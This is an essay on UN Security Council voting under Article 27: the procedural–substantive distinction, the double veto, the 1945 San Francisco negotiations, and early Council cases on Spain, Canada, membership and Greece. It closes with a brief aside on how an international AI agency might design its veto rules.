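# Procedural and Substantive Votes in the UN Security Council, the Double Veto, and What They Imply for Voting in an AI Agency

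## How the Security Council votes and why the category of a question matters

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states and primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent members. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. All UN members have agreed to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, so the rule that determines when it has made one is important. Article 27 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, sets that rule.

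### Article 27 and its arithmetic

The current text of Article 27 of the UN Charter has three paragraphs. Paragraph 1 gives each Council member one vote. Under paragraph 2, any nine votes carry a decision on "procedural matters". Paragraph 3 covers "all other matters", which diplomats call substantive or non-procedural. Decisions on these also need nine votes, but the nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members".

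Under paragraph 3, a permanent member's negative vote defeats a substantive proposal that otherwise has enough votes. This is commonly called a "veto", though the word does not appear in the article. If only eight members support a proposal, a permanent member's "no" is not a veto, because the proposal fails anyway. On a procedural matter, a permanent member's "no" counts the same as any other member's.

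The Council began with eleven members and a threshold of seven votes. An amendment that took effect on 31 August 1965 raised the threshold to nine, and four new elected seats brought the Council to fifteen members.

| | Until August 1965 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent members | 5 | 5 |
| Elected members | 6 | 10 |
| Votes needed for any decision | 7 | 9 |
| Elected members' votes needed when all five permanent members vote in favour | 2 | 4 |
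| Elected members who can block any decision by withholding their votes together | 5 | 7 |

Before the 1965 enlargement, a procedural decision needed seven votes and the Council had only six elected members, so at least one permanent member had to support it. Since then, nine of the ten elected members have been able to carry a procedural decision against all five permanent members.

The Council does not count a permanent member's abstention as a veto, although "concurring votes", taken literally, would mean five votes in favour. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's early voting practice, lists sixty-four seemingly substantive decisions that the Council adopted between 1946 and 1954 while one or more permanent members abstained. One of them, on 4 March 1949, recommended Israel for UN membership by nine votes to one, with a permanent member abstaining. Some elected members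 doubted that this met the terms of paragraph 3, and one objection was that the Council could not establish principles that modified the Charter, but nobody formally challenged the president's announcement that the resolution had passed. The United Nations' *Voting System*, a short public guide, now describes abstention as the option for a permanent member that does not fully agree with a text but does not want to block it.

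Paragraph 3 also makes an exception for decisions under the Charter's provisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, where a party to the dispute must abstain even if it is a permanent member. To apply the exception, somebody has to establish that a dispute exists and who the parties are. The Council faced this problem in February 1946, when Syria and Lebanon brought a complaint against France and the United Kingdom. One motion would have made the existence of a dispute a procedural question. Its supporters argued that otherwise a permanent member could vote against the finding and avoid having to abstain. A permanent member replied that nobody could make such a finding without evaluating the substance of the case. The Council decided not to vote on the motion, and France and the United Kingdom abstained voluntarily, without conceding that there was a dispute. The larger argument over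 procedural and substantive matters has the same form.

### One count, two results

Suppose a proposal receives eleven votes for and two against, with two abstentions, and both negative votes come from permanent members. The proposal passes if it is procedural, because it needs only nine votes, but fails if it is substantive, because either of the negative votes is enough to defeat it. Whoever decides which category the proposal belongs to can therefore decide whether it passes.

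The Council produced this count twice in 2026, both times on Iran and with the same states on the same sides. UN sanctions against Iran had come back into force in September 2025, after France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered a "snapback" mechanism attached to the 2015 nuclear agreement. Russia and China maintain that the mechanism never took effect. On 9 June 2026 they objected to a meeting about the committee that oversees the sanctions, and Russia asked for a vote on whether to hold it. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, eleven members voted to adopt the agenda, China and Russia voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The agenda passed and the debate began.

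On 17 September the United States asked the Council to extend for a year the mandate of a panel of experts to monitor the same sanctions. This time the proposal failed, with eleven members in favour, Russia and China against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (Associated Press, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*).

The Council has always treated the adoption of an agenda as procedural, so Russia and China had no veto to use in June. In September the Council treated the extension of the panel's mandate as substantive, but members could have disputed that category. The United States could have argued that the extension was procedural because the panel was a "subsidiary organ". Article 29 of the Charter lets the Council create such organs, and it appears under the heading "Procedure". Russia could have answered that deciding who will watch for breaches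 of sanctions is clearly a matter of substance. The American argument would have been weak, but members of the Council had a similar dispute in 1948, over a sub-committee to hear evidence. In such a dispute, members cannot tell from a count of eleven to two whether the proposal has passed.

### The preliminary question and the double veto

The question of whether a proposal is procedural or substantive is called the preliminary question. Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote* (2024) traces the term to the San Francisco conference of 1945, which drew up the Charter. Members can vote on this question separately, but the majority required depends on whether the preliminary question is itself procedural.

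Council members have disagreed about whether, under Article 27, the veto applies to the preliminary question of whether a matter is procedural. Some hold that choosing a voting rule is clearly a procedural decision. Others reply that the choice determines whether a permanent member can protect its interests, and that nothing in the Charter places it among procedural matters. Another vote would not settle the dispute, because it would be just as unclear which majority that vote needed. In the San Francisco Statement of June 1945, which is not part of the Charter, the great powers declared that a decision on the preliminary question needs the concurring votes of the permanent members.

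With that answer in place, one permanent member can defeat a proposal that nearly everyone else regards as procedural. In the imagined September case it would take two steps:

1. The Council votes on whether to treat the American draft as procedural. Eleven members say yes. Russia votes no, and because the preliminary question is substantive, its vote is a veto. The Council must therefore treat the draft as substantive.
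2. The Council votes on the draft itself. Eleven members again vote in favour. Russia votes no, and its vote is again a veto, because the first step has made the draft a substantive matter. The draft fails.

In a double veto, a permanent member first vetoes the treatment of a proposal as procedural, which makes the proposal subject to veto, and then vetoes the proposal itself. It can do both alone, even if the other fourteen Council members vote the other way.

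The Council need not vote on the preliminary question before it takes the main vote. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Eight points on 'preliminary question' or 'double veto'*, stress that "preliminary" has a legal sense here and not a chronological one, because nobody can interpret the result of the main vote until the category is settled. The Council voted on the preliminary question five times up to 1954, and on three of those occasions it took the main vote first. Members who wanted to settle the category first argued that a state should know what majority a proposal needs before voting on it. Their opponents pointed out that the category matters only if a proposal has enough votes and a permanent member has opposed it, so the Council might as well take the main vote first. When it does, the later vote on the preliminary question determines whether a permanent member's "no" was a veto or just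 one vote in a losing minority.

Sievers and Daws, who wrote a standard handbook on the Council's procedure, consider it firmly established that a permanent member can veto the preliminary question of whether a matter is procedural. But in 1950 the Council's president declared a proposal procedural over the negative vote of a permanent member, and the declaration stood. Sievers and Daws also call "double veto" a partial misnomer, since members can raise the preliminary question without anybody casting two vetoes. For example, if too few members vote to treat a matter as procedural, the claim fails for lack of votes, and the objector needs only one veto, on the proposal itself.

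News reports add to the confusion by using "double veto" for vetoes by two permanent members, although in the technical sense a double veto needs only one. *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, from Anadolu Agency, used the term for the defeat of the American draft in September 2026, when two permanent members voted against it. Either vote alone would have defeated the draft, and neither concerned the preliminary question.

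### Why doubt favours the veto

Much of this trouble arises because the Charter does not list the matters in either category. The closest it comes is Articles 28 to 32, which are headed "Procedure" and cover the Council's meetings, its subsidiary organs, its rules of procedure and the participation of states that are not members of the Council. But the heading does not define procedural matters, and Article 27 does not refer to it. In 1946 a committee of experts discussed a rule that would have set out the majority required for each type of decision, but agreed to postpone the matter. The Council instead adopted rule 40, which only refers members back to the Charter.

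Practice has settled how to classify some questions. By the mid-1950s members accepted without objection that a procedural vote was enough to put an item on the agenda, change the order of items, adjourn a meeting, or remove an item from the list of matters before the Council. They had disputed whether it was enough to keep an item on that list, invite outsiders, postpone a discussion, create fact-finding bodies, ask the General Assembly for recommendations, or decide on the admission of new UN members.

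Precedent accumulates slowly. The Council had taken 727 decisions by vote by the end of August 1954, but most of its votes did not show whether the matter was procedural or substantive. According to the United Nations study, a vote shows the category only when a proposal receives the required number of votes and a permanent member has voted against it. The matter was procedural if the Council then treats the proposal as adopted, and substantive if it treats the proposal as rejected. A unanimous vote fits either category, as does a proposal that falls short of the required number.

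Where practice has not settled whether a question is procedural, the wording of Article 27 matters a great deal. Paragraph 2 covers procedural matters, and paragraph 3 covers all other decisions. Paragraph 3 is therefore a residual rule, which sets the voting requirement for every decision that a treaty does not list, and it contains the veto. A member that wants a majority vote has to show that its proposal is procedural, and if it cannot, the veto applies.

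The way the Council frames the preliminary question also favors treating a matter as substantive. Members vote on whether the matter is procedural, so a permanent member that blocks the motion leaves the matter substantive. If they voted instead on whether it is substantive, and that motion needed the same unanimity, a permanent member that wanted a majority to decide could veto the motion and open the matter to a procedural vote. The power to veto a classification therefore helps whichever side benefits when the motion fails, and in the Council that has been the side that wants a veto on the proposal itself.

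The founders of an international agency for artificial intelligence could reverse the default by listing the few decisions that a veto can stop, such as sanctions or the admission of members, and leaving everything else, including technical standards, to a majority vote. But this limit may not hold if the states with a veto can also dispute whether a decision is on the list.

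## 1919 to 1945: from League unanimity to the San Francisco Statement

In 1919 diplomats wrote the distinction between procedure and substance into the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The distinction mattered more in the League than it does in the UN, because every member of the League's Council, large or small, could block a substantive decision.

### Unanimity in the League Council

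The Covenant required the agreement of all members represented at a meeting, except where it expressly provided otherwise. Article 5 let a majority decide "matters of procedure", including the appointment of committees "to investigate particular matters". On paper, a majority of the League Council could therefore open an inquiry against the wishes of a great power.

In practice the League Council was stricter. The governments that sponsored the San Francisco conference described how the Council voted in their Statement of June 1945, which the United Nations study of early voting practice reprints in full. Most disputes reached the Council under Article 11 of the Covenant, where it always required unanimity, even for a decision to investigate, and counted the votes of the parties to the dispute. A state could therefore block an inquiry into its own conduct. The parties lost their votes only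 under Article 15, a separate procedure for disputes. The sponsors had a motive to emphasize these rules, since they made the veto the sponsors were defending look mild.

Forde and Evatt (1945), two Australian ministers at San Francisco, recalled in a cable to their acting prime minister (*Forde and Evatt to Chifley*) that no country had been able to stop the League Council from hearing and discussing a matter. They doubted that enough states would ratify a new charter that let a country do so.

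### Dumbarton Oaks and the Yalta formula

American, British and Soviet delegations met from August 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, to draft proposals for a new organisation. A Chinese delegation joined a second round of talks. The four governments agreed that the great powers would sit permanently on a Security Council, but not on how it should vote, so they published their proposals without a voting rule.

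The American side accepted that a great power must be able to keep its own forces out of a Council operation. In *Byrnes Describes Early Differences*, which newspapers published after he had left office as US Secretary of State, Byrnes recalled that the Soviet delegation went further and insisted on unanimity among the major powers for every decision.

The hardest case was a dispute to which a great power was a party. Stettinius led the American delegation and soon became Secretary of State. He noted in *Stettinius Diary* that he and Alexander Cadogan, the chief British delegate, warned the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, that small nations would never accept a great power voting in its own dispute. Gromyko was unmoved. President Roosevelt then raised the matter with him, and Stettinius handed the President a draft cable to Stalin that the diplomat Charles Bohlen had prepared. The draft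 appealed to the American tradition that parties to a dispute never vote on their own case.

After the talks, a draft memorandum in the State Department's files put Council voting first among the open questions. This included how far the permanent members could veto discussion, the issue that later nearly broke up the San Francisco conference.

In December 1944 Roosevelt sent Stalin a compromise that separated two stages of a dispute. While the Council was trying to settle a dispute peacefully, a party to it would have to abstain, even if it was a great power. Once the Council turned to enforcement, a great power could vote and veto, even in its own case. The American delegation presented this formula at Yalta on 6 February 1945. *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)* (1945) reproduces the text, which is close to the wording of Article 27 and has the same two categories, "procedural matters"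 and "all other matters".

The Americans attached an explanation to the formula. An unsigned paper of the same day in the State Department (1945) records gives their reasons for allowing free discussion in the Council: nobody could prevent discussion in the General Assembly anyway, any quarrel between the great powers would become public whatever the voting rule, and open debate would show that those powers trusted one another. Stettinius (1945), in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union*, later cited two paragraphs calling for full discussion at all times, from the statement he had made at Yalta on Roosevelt's behalf. He wrote that the Soviet and British representatives had accepted that statement the day after he made it.

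But the formula did not include the promise of free discussion made in the American explanation. It also did not define "procedural matters" or specify who would decide which matters were procedural.

### The questionnaire

The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China sponsored the San Francisco conference, which opened in April 1945. The other delegations received the Yalta formula as a finished text. The committee on the Security Council began debating it on 17 May, and New Zealand's delegation immediately objected that its meaning was far from clear. It asked the sponsors to explain exactly which decisions a permanent member could veto.

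Only the British replied. According to an earlier cable from Forde and Australian external affairs minister Herbert Evatt, Cadogan said that in his personal opinion a permanent member could veto a recommendation to the parties but not an inquiry or investigation. Evatt disagreed, saying that on a strict legal reading the veto covered the draft's whole section on peaceful settlement, and that the only exception was the rule that parties must abstain.

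Evatt agreed with this reading but thought the result was indefensible. He accepted a veto on sanctions, because the great powers had to stay united when the Council used force, but he found no satisfactory argument for a veto on peaceful settlement. Under the draft, one great power with no part in a dispute could stop the Council from helping to settle it, even if the ten other Council members and all the parties wanted that help. He also complained that the great powers could veto enforcement by regional bodies and any amendment of the Charter, so later generations could not remove the veto without the great powers' consent.

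Fourteen delegations supported the Australian position on peaceful settlement, among them Canada, Belgium, Brazil, Egypt and Mexico. Besides the sponsors, only Ukraine, Byelorussia, Czechoslovakia, Norway and Yugoslavia spoke against it. South Africa intended to vote for the formula for the sake of great-power unity, not on its merits. France took the same position, although it had proposed limiting the veto to "decisions" and exempting "recommendations". A New York Times report, preserved in Papers Past's *Voting Procedure*, said on 22 May that the small nations had the votes to defeat the great powers on this issue, with the twenty Latin American delegations holding the balance.

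On 18 May the committee set up a sub-committee of the four sponsors and six other states to clear up the doubts. The Soviet representative suggested that the non-sponsoring members write down their questions. The Australians drafted fifteen, and the list grew to twenty-two before it went to the sponsors on 22 May. Question 19 was whether the veto applied to the preliminary question of whether a matter is procedural, or whether that question was itself procedural.

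The sponsors soon regretted the invitation. According to the State Department's *Minutes of the Fifty-Fifth Meeting (Executive Session) of the United States Delegation* (1945), Leo Pasvolsky, who negotiated the text for the United States, blamed the questionnaire on an ill-considered Soviet remark. By 26 May the Soviet delegation wanted to issue only a general statement. The British felt committed to answering the questions one by one and offered to draft replies, though the sponsors had already agreed to leave some questions unanswered.

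The British position had been shifting too. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1945) described a retreat "step by step", from a veto that seemed as if it might cover only sanctions to one that, by the end of May, also covered sending commissions to investigate disputes. Evatt complained that London had not kept the Dominions informed of how it read the formula.

### The quarrel over discussion

On the evening of 1 June, Gromyko gave the other sponsors and France a reply from Moscow. The Soviet view was that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute, unless that member was a party to it. Evatt had said the formula meant the same thing, but he wanted to change it, while Moscow wanted to keep it.

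The other four powers answered the next day, and Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, described the meeting to Commonwealth delegates on 3 June. As Forde and Evatt reported it, Stettinius said that the United States could not sign a Charter with this meaning, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg said that the Senate would never approve one. Halifax told Gromyko that the Soviet reading was entirely unacceptable to Britain. The Chinese and French delegates leaned towards the Anglo-American view, though less forcefully. Halifax had cabled London that the conference could stop its work, amend the draft over Soviet opposition, or finish the Charter and keep it out of force until the great powers agreed on the veto. He feared that the first course would produce no organisation and the second an organisation without the Soviet Union, so he recommended the third.

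*Memorandum by Mr. Robert W. Hartley of the United States Delegation* (Hartley, 1945) records that Stettinius and Gromyko argued the point for an hour on 4 June. Gromyko said that the first step towards enforcement might ultimately lead to war, and that the war just fought had shown the need for unanimity from that step onward. He said discussion could be the most important link in the chain of events. He promised that a permanent member would use this veto only in rare cases, to protect the organisation.

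Pasvolsky replied that the Council could not work without hearing a case. He asked how a permanent member could refuse to discuss a situation before knowing what it was. Stettinius gave the hypothetical example of a dispute between Mexico and Honduras over fishing rights. A Soviet delegate, Kirill Novikov, said the Council would obviously have to vote before discussing it. His colleague Sergei Golunsky agreed, since somebody had to put the matter on the agenda. He said the only issue was whether the vote would be procedural. Pasvolsky denied that any vote was necessary. When Golunsky asked how the Council would choose between several waiting cases, Pasvolsky said it would then be deciding only their order.

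When Stettinius read out Roosevelt's explanation from the Yalta minutes, Gromyko answered that this was an interpretation of the Yalta decision and not the decision itself. He was right about the text, and members of the Council later made a similar objection to the San Francisco Statement.

By then Washington had taken the matter to Stalin. Harry Hopkins, a former aide to Roosevelt, was already in Moscow holding talks for President Truman. He and Ambassador Averell Harriman raised the voting question at their last meeting with Stalin, on 6 June. Harriman (1945), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the President*, told Truman that Stalin had not understood the dispute at all until then. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, defended the Soviet position, but Stalin overruled him and accepted the American one. Stalin added that a country was not virtuous because it was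 small, and that small nations had caused a good deal of trouble in the world.

The five powers met in San Francisco on the afternoon of 7 June to hear the Soviet decision. Within an hour of the meeting's end, Stettinius had told the conference's steering committee and then the press about it. At the next day's delegation meeting, he asked his colleagues to play down the Soviet defeat, according to the State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945).

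Moscow's defeat was narrow, because it gave up the veto on discussion but permanent members kept the veto on investigation. Three weeks earlier, Cadogan had thought they did not have that veto. The New York Times correspondent reported, in a dispatch preserved in Papers Past's *Veto on Discussion*, that the terms fell short of the original American position.

### What the Statement contains

The sponsors issued their Statement the same day, and France subscribed to it. Part I covers the voting system as a whole in ten numbered paragraphs, and Part II answers Question 19 in two paragraphs. The table shows how the Statement treats the main steps the Council might take.

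| Step | Can a permanent member veto it? | Place in the Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt rules, choose how to select a president, fix meetings | No | Part I, paragraph 2 |
| Establish bodies the Council needs for its work | No | Part I, paragraph 2 |
| Invite a party to a dispute to take part | No | Part I, paragraph 2 |
| Consider and discuss a dispute that a state has brought | No | Part I, paragraph 3 |
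| Remind members of their general duty to settle disputes peacefully | No | Part I, paragraph 3 |
| Order an investigation | Yes | Part I, paragraphs 4 and 5 |
| Call on states to settle their differences | Yes | Part I, paragraphs 4 and 5 |
| Make recommendations to the parties | Yes | Part I, paragraphs 4 and 5 |
| Determine or remove a threat to peace | Yes | Part I, paragraph 1 |
| Decide whether a matter is procedural | Yes | Part II, paragraph 2 |

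In paragraph 1 the sponsors divide the Council's decisions into two groups. Decisions that involve "direct measures" to settle disputes, deal with threats to peace or suppress breaches of it need the votes of all five permanent members. All other decisions are procedural and can pass with any seven votes. This reverses the default in Article 27, which makes every decision open to veto unless it is procedural. A member could cite paragraph 1 to argue that a doubtful proposal needs only seven votes, provided it could show that the proposal involved no direct measure.

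Paragraph 2 gives examples of procedural decisions, all from the section of the draft that became Articles 28 to 32 of the Charter. The sponsors' draft of 26 May also said that several other important decisions would probably be procedural, but the final text omits this. A later paper in the State Department's files records that deputies of the five powers had agreed at meetings in May that calling a special session of the General Assembly was procedural, but the sponsors left that out as well.

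Paragraph 3 contains the Soviet concession that no Council member can "alone" prevent the Council from considering and discussing a dispute or situation that a state has brought to it, or stop the parties from being heard. The sponsors did not settle whether the Council must vote before a discussion starts, a question that had divided Pasvolsky and Golunsky. The Council later began voting on its agenda when members objected to an item, as Golunsky had expected, but it decided these votes by a procedural majority.

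Paragraph 4 of the San Francisco Statement applies the veto to Council decisions that go beyond discussion. The sponsors wrote that such decisions may have major political consequences and may even start a "chain of events" that ends in enforcement. The chain starts when the Council decides to investigate, calls on states to settle their differences, or makes recommendations. Paragraph 5 explains that an investigation might aggravate a situation or lead the Council to find a danger to peace, which would oblige it to take further steps. A recommendation, even one that every party to the dispute had requested, might commit the Council to a course that it could abandon only by failing in its responsibilities.

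The rest of Part I defends the formula. Paragraphs 6 and 7 compare it with the League's rule, under which every Council member had a veto. The sponsors conclude, in a sentence the Chinese delegation proposed, that they are giving the permanent members no new right. That is true, but the smaller states on the League Council had held the same right and would now lose it. In paragraph 8 the sponsors reassure these states that five elected members together can also block a decision. Each permanent member, however, can do so alone. Paragraphs 9 and 10 give the sponsors' main justification and call the formula essential to the new organisation.

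In Part II the sponsors say that Part I makes the answers to the questionnaire clear, except for Question 19. They begin their answer to that question by claiming that the draft Charter itself indicates which vote applies to the Council's various functions. They thought it unlikely that the Council would ever have to decide whether a matter "of great importance" was procedural. If it did, the decision would need seven votes, including those of all the permanent members. The Council held its first such vote about a year later, on 26 June 1946.

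On a narrower reading of this answer, the permanent members' veto on the preliminary question covers only matters that the Charter leaves in doubt, because the Charter already indicates whether most matters are procedural or substantive. A permanent member could not use it to turn a listed example, such as an invitation to a party, into a substantive matter. But the sponsors did not say how to settle a disagreement over whether the Charter leaves a matter in doubt, so a determined permanent member could dispute that too.

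### Two paragraphs that conflict

A proposal that the Council set up a three-person commission to visit a border and report on who fired first would fit both paragraph 2 and paragraph 5. Under paragraph 2, any seven votes are enough to establish bodies that the Council needs for its functions. Under paragraph 5, a permanent member can veto an investigation, and the sponsors mention "dispatching a commission of inquiry" as one way to conduct it.

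A member could try to reconcile them by looking at the body's purpose. A committee to draft rules or check credentials would be procedural, and one that examines a state's conduct would be substantive. The sponsors probably had this distinction in mind, although they did not write it down. It is hard to apply to a body with a modest task, such as collecting statements from willing witnesses. Another method is to split the proposal, so that the Council first decides whether to investigate, subject to veto, and then creates the commission by a procedural vote. The majority would then control only the details of an inquiry that every permanent member had allowed.

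Article 5 of the League Covenant treated the appointment of investigating committees as procedure, the opposite of the sponsors' position at San Francisco. The sponsors mentioned only the League's practice, which was to require unanimity on investigations. Members of the Security Council faced this conflict in 1948, over a sub-committee to hear evidence on Czechoslovakia.

The boundary between paragraphs 3 and 4 is almost as thin. A single permanent member cannot stop the Council from reminding states of their general duty to settle disputes peacefully, but it can stop the Council from calling on them to settle their differences. The intended distinction is presumably between a general appeal and a demand addressed to named states in a particular dispute. A resolution that recalled the general duty during a crisis, with the parties present, could count as either.

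### How far the chain of events reaches

The sponsors' reason for applying the veto to an early step is that it may lead to enforcement. If that reason is enough, the veto should apply to every step that may lead to enforcement, and very little would remain outside it.

Discussion would be the first thing to lose its exemption from the veto. Gromyko had made this argument on 4 June, and Pasvolsky conceded that discussion could have serious consequences, though he thought this would be rare. He even accepted that permanent members should be able to veto a motion to stop a discussion that was making matters worse. Golunsky pointed out that it would be odd if one member could prevent the Council from ending a debate but not from starting one.

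The chain-of-events argument would also subject most of the examples in paragraph 2 to the veto. An emergency meeting can begin the Council's involvement, an invitation gives one party a platform to accuse another, and a new body may become an inquiry. Perhaps only the method of selecting a president and some internal rules would remain procedural. The argument therefore cannot explain where the Statement draws the line between procedural and substantive votes, because an investigation and a discussion can both start such a chain.

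The Americans had a separate reason for exempting discussion from the veto, which was that the Council must know the facts before it can judge. This is a good reason, but it also applies to investigation. If a permanent member should not refuse to discuss a situation it does not yet understand, it is hard to see why it may refuse to let the Council find out what happened. Cadogan's line of 17 May, which exempted inquiry from the veto but not recommendations, fits this reasoning better than the line the sponsors finally chose.

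Several American delegates also had doubts. At the meeting of 26 May, Vandenberg asked why investigation needed unanimity at all, and Pasvolsky could only answer that the other three sponsors and France wanted it. Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, could not follow paragraph 5 and tried to have it removed, but the other powers objected strongly. He then asked for softer wording, under which the chain would "usually" begin with an investigation and a finding of danger "may" oblige the Council to act. The final text has neither change. Vandenberg remarked that a chain that begins need not finish, and John Foster Dulles, an adviser to the delegation, agreed that only some investigations would lead to force. Dulles also passed on a more technical objection from Peter Fraser, New Zealand's prime minister, that recent amendments had freed the Council from any duty to take further steps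 after an investigation. Pasvolsky thought Fraser had misread the amendments.

An investigation cannot by itself carry a permanent member into war, because that member can still veto the recommendation that follows and every enforcement measure after that. An early veto spares it the political difficulty of casting a later one, when a commission has published its findings and the public expects the Council to act. A government may well care about this, but having to defend an awkward vote is much less serious than being forced to fight, which was the danger the sponsors invoked.

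### The great powers' case and the reply

In paragraph 9, their central justification, the sponsors argued that the permanent members would carry the main responsibility for peace and could not be expected to accept a duty to act on "so serious a matter" because of a decision they had opposed. They concluded that majority voting in the Council was practicable only if non-procedural decisions required the permanent members' unanimity.

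Pasvolsky told his colleagues that the case for the formula rested on the major powers' responsibility to supply the organisation's forces. Senator Tom Connally recalled that the greatest difficulty in the American fight over joining the League had been that other states might commit a nation without its approval. A veto removed that objection. Gromyko made a similar argument for the Soviet Union. *Strong Council Needed*, on Papers Past, reports a speech in late May in which he defended the great powers' special position as the way to an effective organisation without the League's defects, and opposed Fraser's amendments.

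Evatt had already accepted this argument for enforcement. If the Council orders sanctions or military action, the great powers must bear much of the burden, so they have a claim to a veto. But an offer of mediation between two other states places no burden on a permanent member and commits none of its soldiers. The sponsors could extend their justification to peaceful settlement only through the chain-of-events argument. If that argument fails, paragraph 9 supports little beyond a veto on enforcement.

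In private discussions among the Americans, Nelson Rockefeller, who handled relations with the Latin American delegations, thought it impossible to justify a unanimity rule for peaceful settlement, and said that the four powers would gain more respect from a completely honest statement. Vandenberg wanted to tell the smaller states plainly that the rule stood because Roosevelt had made an agreement with the other powers, which only all of them together could change. Pasvolsky said the choice was between complete unanimity, a simple majority and the Yalta formula, but another delegate pointed out that there were several other combinations. Australia was asking for one of them, a veto on enforcement but not on peaceful settlement.

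On 8 June Connally told his delegation that he would present the Statement to the sub-committee and suggest that a detailed answer to the questionnaire was no longer necessary. He also intended to tell the small powers that the United States considered the Charter's wording on voting essential to its own membership. Few of them wanted another organisation without the United States, as the League had been, and the Yalta formula went into the Charter as Article 27.

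The conference never wrote the contents of the San Francisco Statement into the Charter. On 26 May Sol Bloom, a member of Congress on the American delegation, had asked what force a declaration by four governments would have if a majority of the organisation later disagreed with them. Pasvolsky had thought the conference might include the declaration's contents in the Charter as a definition of procedural matters.

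## 1946 to 1948: the double veto in use

The San Francisco Statement answered Question 19, but the Council had no rule for applying the answer. Its presidents had to decide which question to put to a vote and when, and then interpret the result. Between June 1946 and May 1948 the Council voted four times on whether a proposal was procedural, and each time it then treated the proposal as substantive. At the time, every decision needed seven of the Council's eleven votes.

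### Spain and Canada in the summer of 1946

In April 1946 Poland asked the Council to act against General Franco's government in Spain. By late June the members could not agree on what to do, and some proposed a resolution that would only keep the Spanish question on the list of matters before the Council. According to the United Nations study of early voting practice, nine members voted for this draft on 26 June and two, including the Soviet Union, voted against. The president, Mexico's delegate, declared it adopted.

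The Soviet delegate objected that the draft was substantive because its preamble contained conclusions of the kind that the Council reaches under Chapter VI of the Charter, on peaceful settlement. The other side replied that only the operative part, where the Council says what it will do, determines the majority a resolution needs. That test would let a majority write a finding against a state into the preamble and attach a harmless instruction. Always counting the preamble, however, would make almost any resolution substantive, because most begin with some view of the case.

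The president then asked those in favour of his ruling to raise their hands. Eight members did so, two permanent members, the Soviet Union and France, voted against, and one member abstained. Since only one permanent member had opposed the draft and nobody had abstained on it, France must have voted to keep Spain on the list and then against the classification that would have let the resolution stand.

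The president concluded that the Council had overruled him, reasoning that it could decide a matter was procedural only if all five permanent members agreed. Some members complained that he had taken this rule from the San Francisco Statement, not the Charter. One elected member observed that the Council had upheld the ruling by eight votes to two. But the president held to his conclusion, and the resolution failed. This was the first double veto, and the Soviet Union had cast it by voting against the draft and then against treating it as procedural.

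The outcome was different at the Council's next meeting, on 10 July, under the same president. Canada, which sat on the UN's Atomic Energy Commission but not on the Council, asked to take part in the Council's discussion of the commission's first report. The president proposed that the Council agree. Nine members voted in favour, the Soviet Union voted against and one member abstained. The Soviet delegate again claimed that the matter was substantive. Supporters of the invitation pointed to Article 31, which is under the heading "Procedure" in the Charter, and to the examples in Part I of the Statement, which include invitations. The Soviet delegate reserved the right to return to the question, and the president invited the Canadian representative to the table.

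If Part II of the Statement applied to every disagreement, the Soviet Union could have demanded a vote on the category and vetoed it, as it had done two weeks earlier. It did not ask for one. This fits the narrower reading of Part II, under which the listed examples would be exempt from the veto. The support is weak, though, because nobody tested that reading. The Soviet Union may have cared less about a Canadian taking part than about a resolution on Spain.

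### Two applications for membership

On 29 August 1946 the Council was considering applications to join the UN. One motion would have postponed the votes on Albania and the Mongolian People's Republic until the Council next took up applications. The president, now Poland's delegate, ruled before any vote that the motion was procedural. At a permanent member's request, he then called for a show of hands on whether it was. Five members voted that it was, four permanent members voted against and two members abstained.

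The president announced that the Council had decided to treat the motion as substantive. He cited the San Francisco Statement and said that a decision to treat it as procedural would have needed the votes of all five permanent members. He did not need that argument, because if members were voting on a proposal to treat the motion as procedural, five votes were too few to pass it however the permanent members voted. None of the four negative votes was therefore a veto, and the case was not a double veto, although it is often listed with the double vetoes because it raised the same question.

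Some members thought that the president had misread the count. They argued that he had made a ruling, and that under the Council's rules of procedure a ruling stands unless a majority overturns it. Only four members had voted against this one. They added that a challenge could succeed only with the votes of all five permanent members. This applied the sponsors' own reasoning in reverse. If one permanent member's vote can stop the Council from calling a matter procedural, it should also be able to stop the Council from overturning a ruling that the matter is procedural. The president kept to his interpretation and invited those who disagreed to challenge it. Two elected members said they disagreed, but nobody pressed for a vote.

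The decision had little effect on later postponements. The United Nations study lists eight occasions between 1947 and 1953 when the Council postponed an item even though a permanent member voted against doing so.

### The Greek question

In 1947 Greece was in a civil war and accused Albania, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia of helping the rebels. The Council had sent a commission to investigate incidents on the frontier, and its Subsidiary Group was still in the area. The permanent members disagreed about what to do next. The General Assembly was due to open its session on 16 September with Greece on its agenda, but Article 12 of the Charter bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks for them.

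On 15 September the American delegate, Herschel Johnson, proposed that the Council ask the Assembly to consider the dispute and make any recommendations it thought appropriate. Under his draft, recorded in the UN Security Council's *202nd meeting* (1947), the Council would also instruct the Secretary-General to hand over the files. Johnson preferred this to dropping the case because the Council would keep its jurisdiction, and the Subsidiary Group could stay where it was and perhaps steady the situation until the Assembly acted.

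Johnson argued that his draft had "no colour of substance". He said it concerned the UN's internal procedure, because it asked one organ to take up a matter that another already had, and that it expressed no view on who was right. William Hodgson of Australia agreed that the Council would only be transferring a subject from one competent body to another.

Oscar Lange of Poland answered that "procedure" meant the Council's internal procedure, and that the Assembly was outside it. He also thought that a proposal's importance had to count. By adopting this one, he said, the Council would be giving up its responsibility and "passing the buck". Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said that the draft dealt with the substance of the Greek question, especially in view of its implications. Joža Vilfan of Yugoslavia, whom the Council had invited to speak, pointed out that the same governments sat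 in the Council and the Assembly, but the two bodies had different powers.

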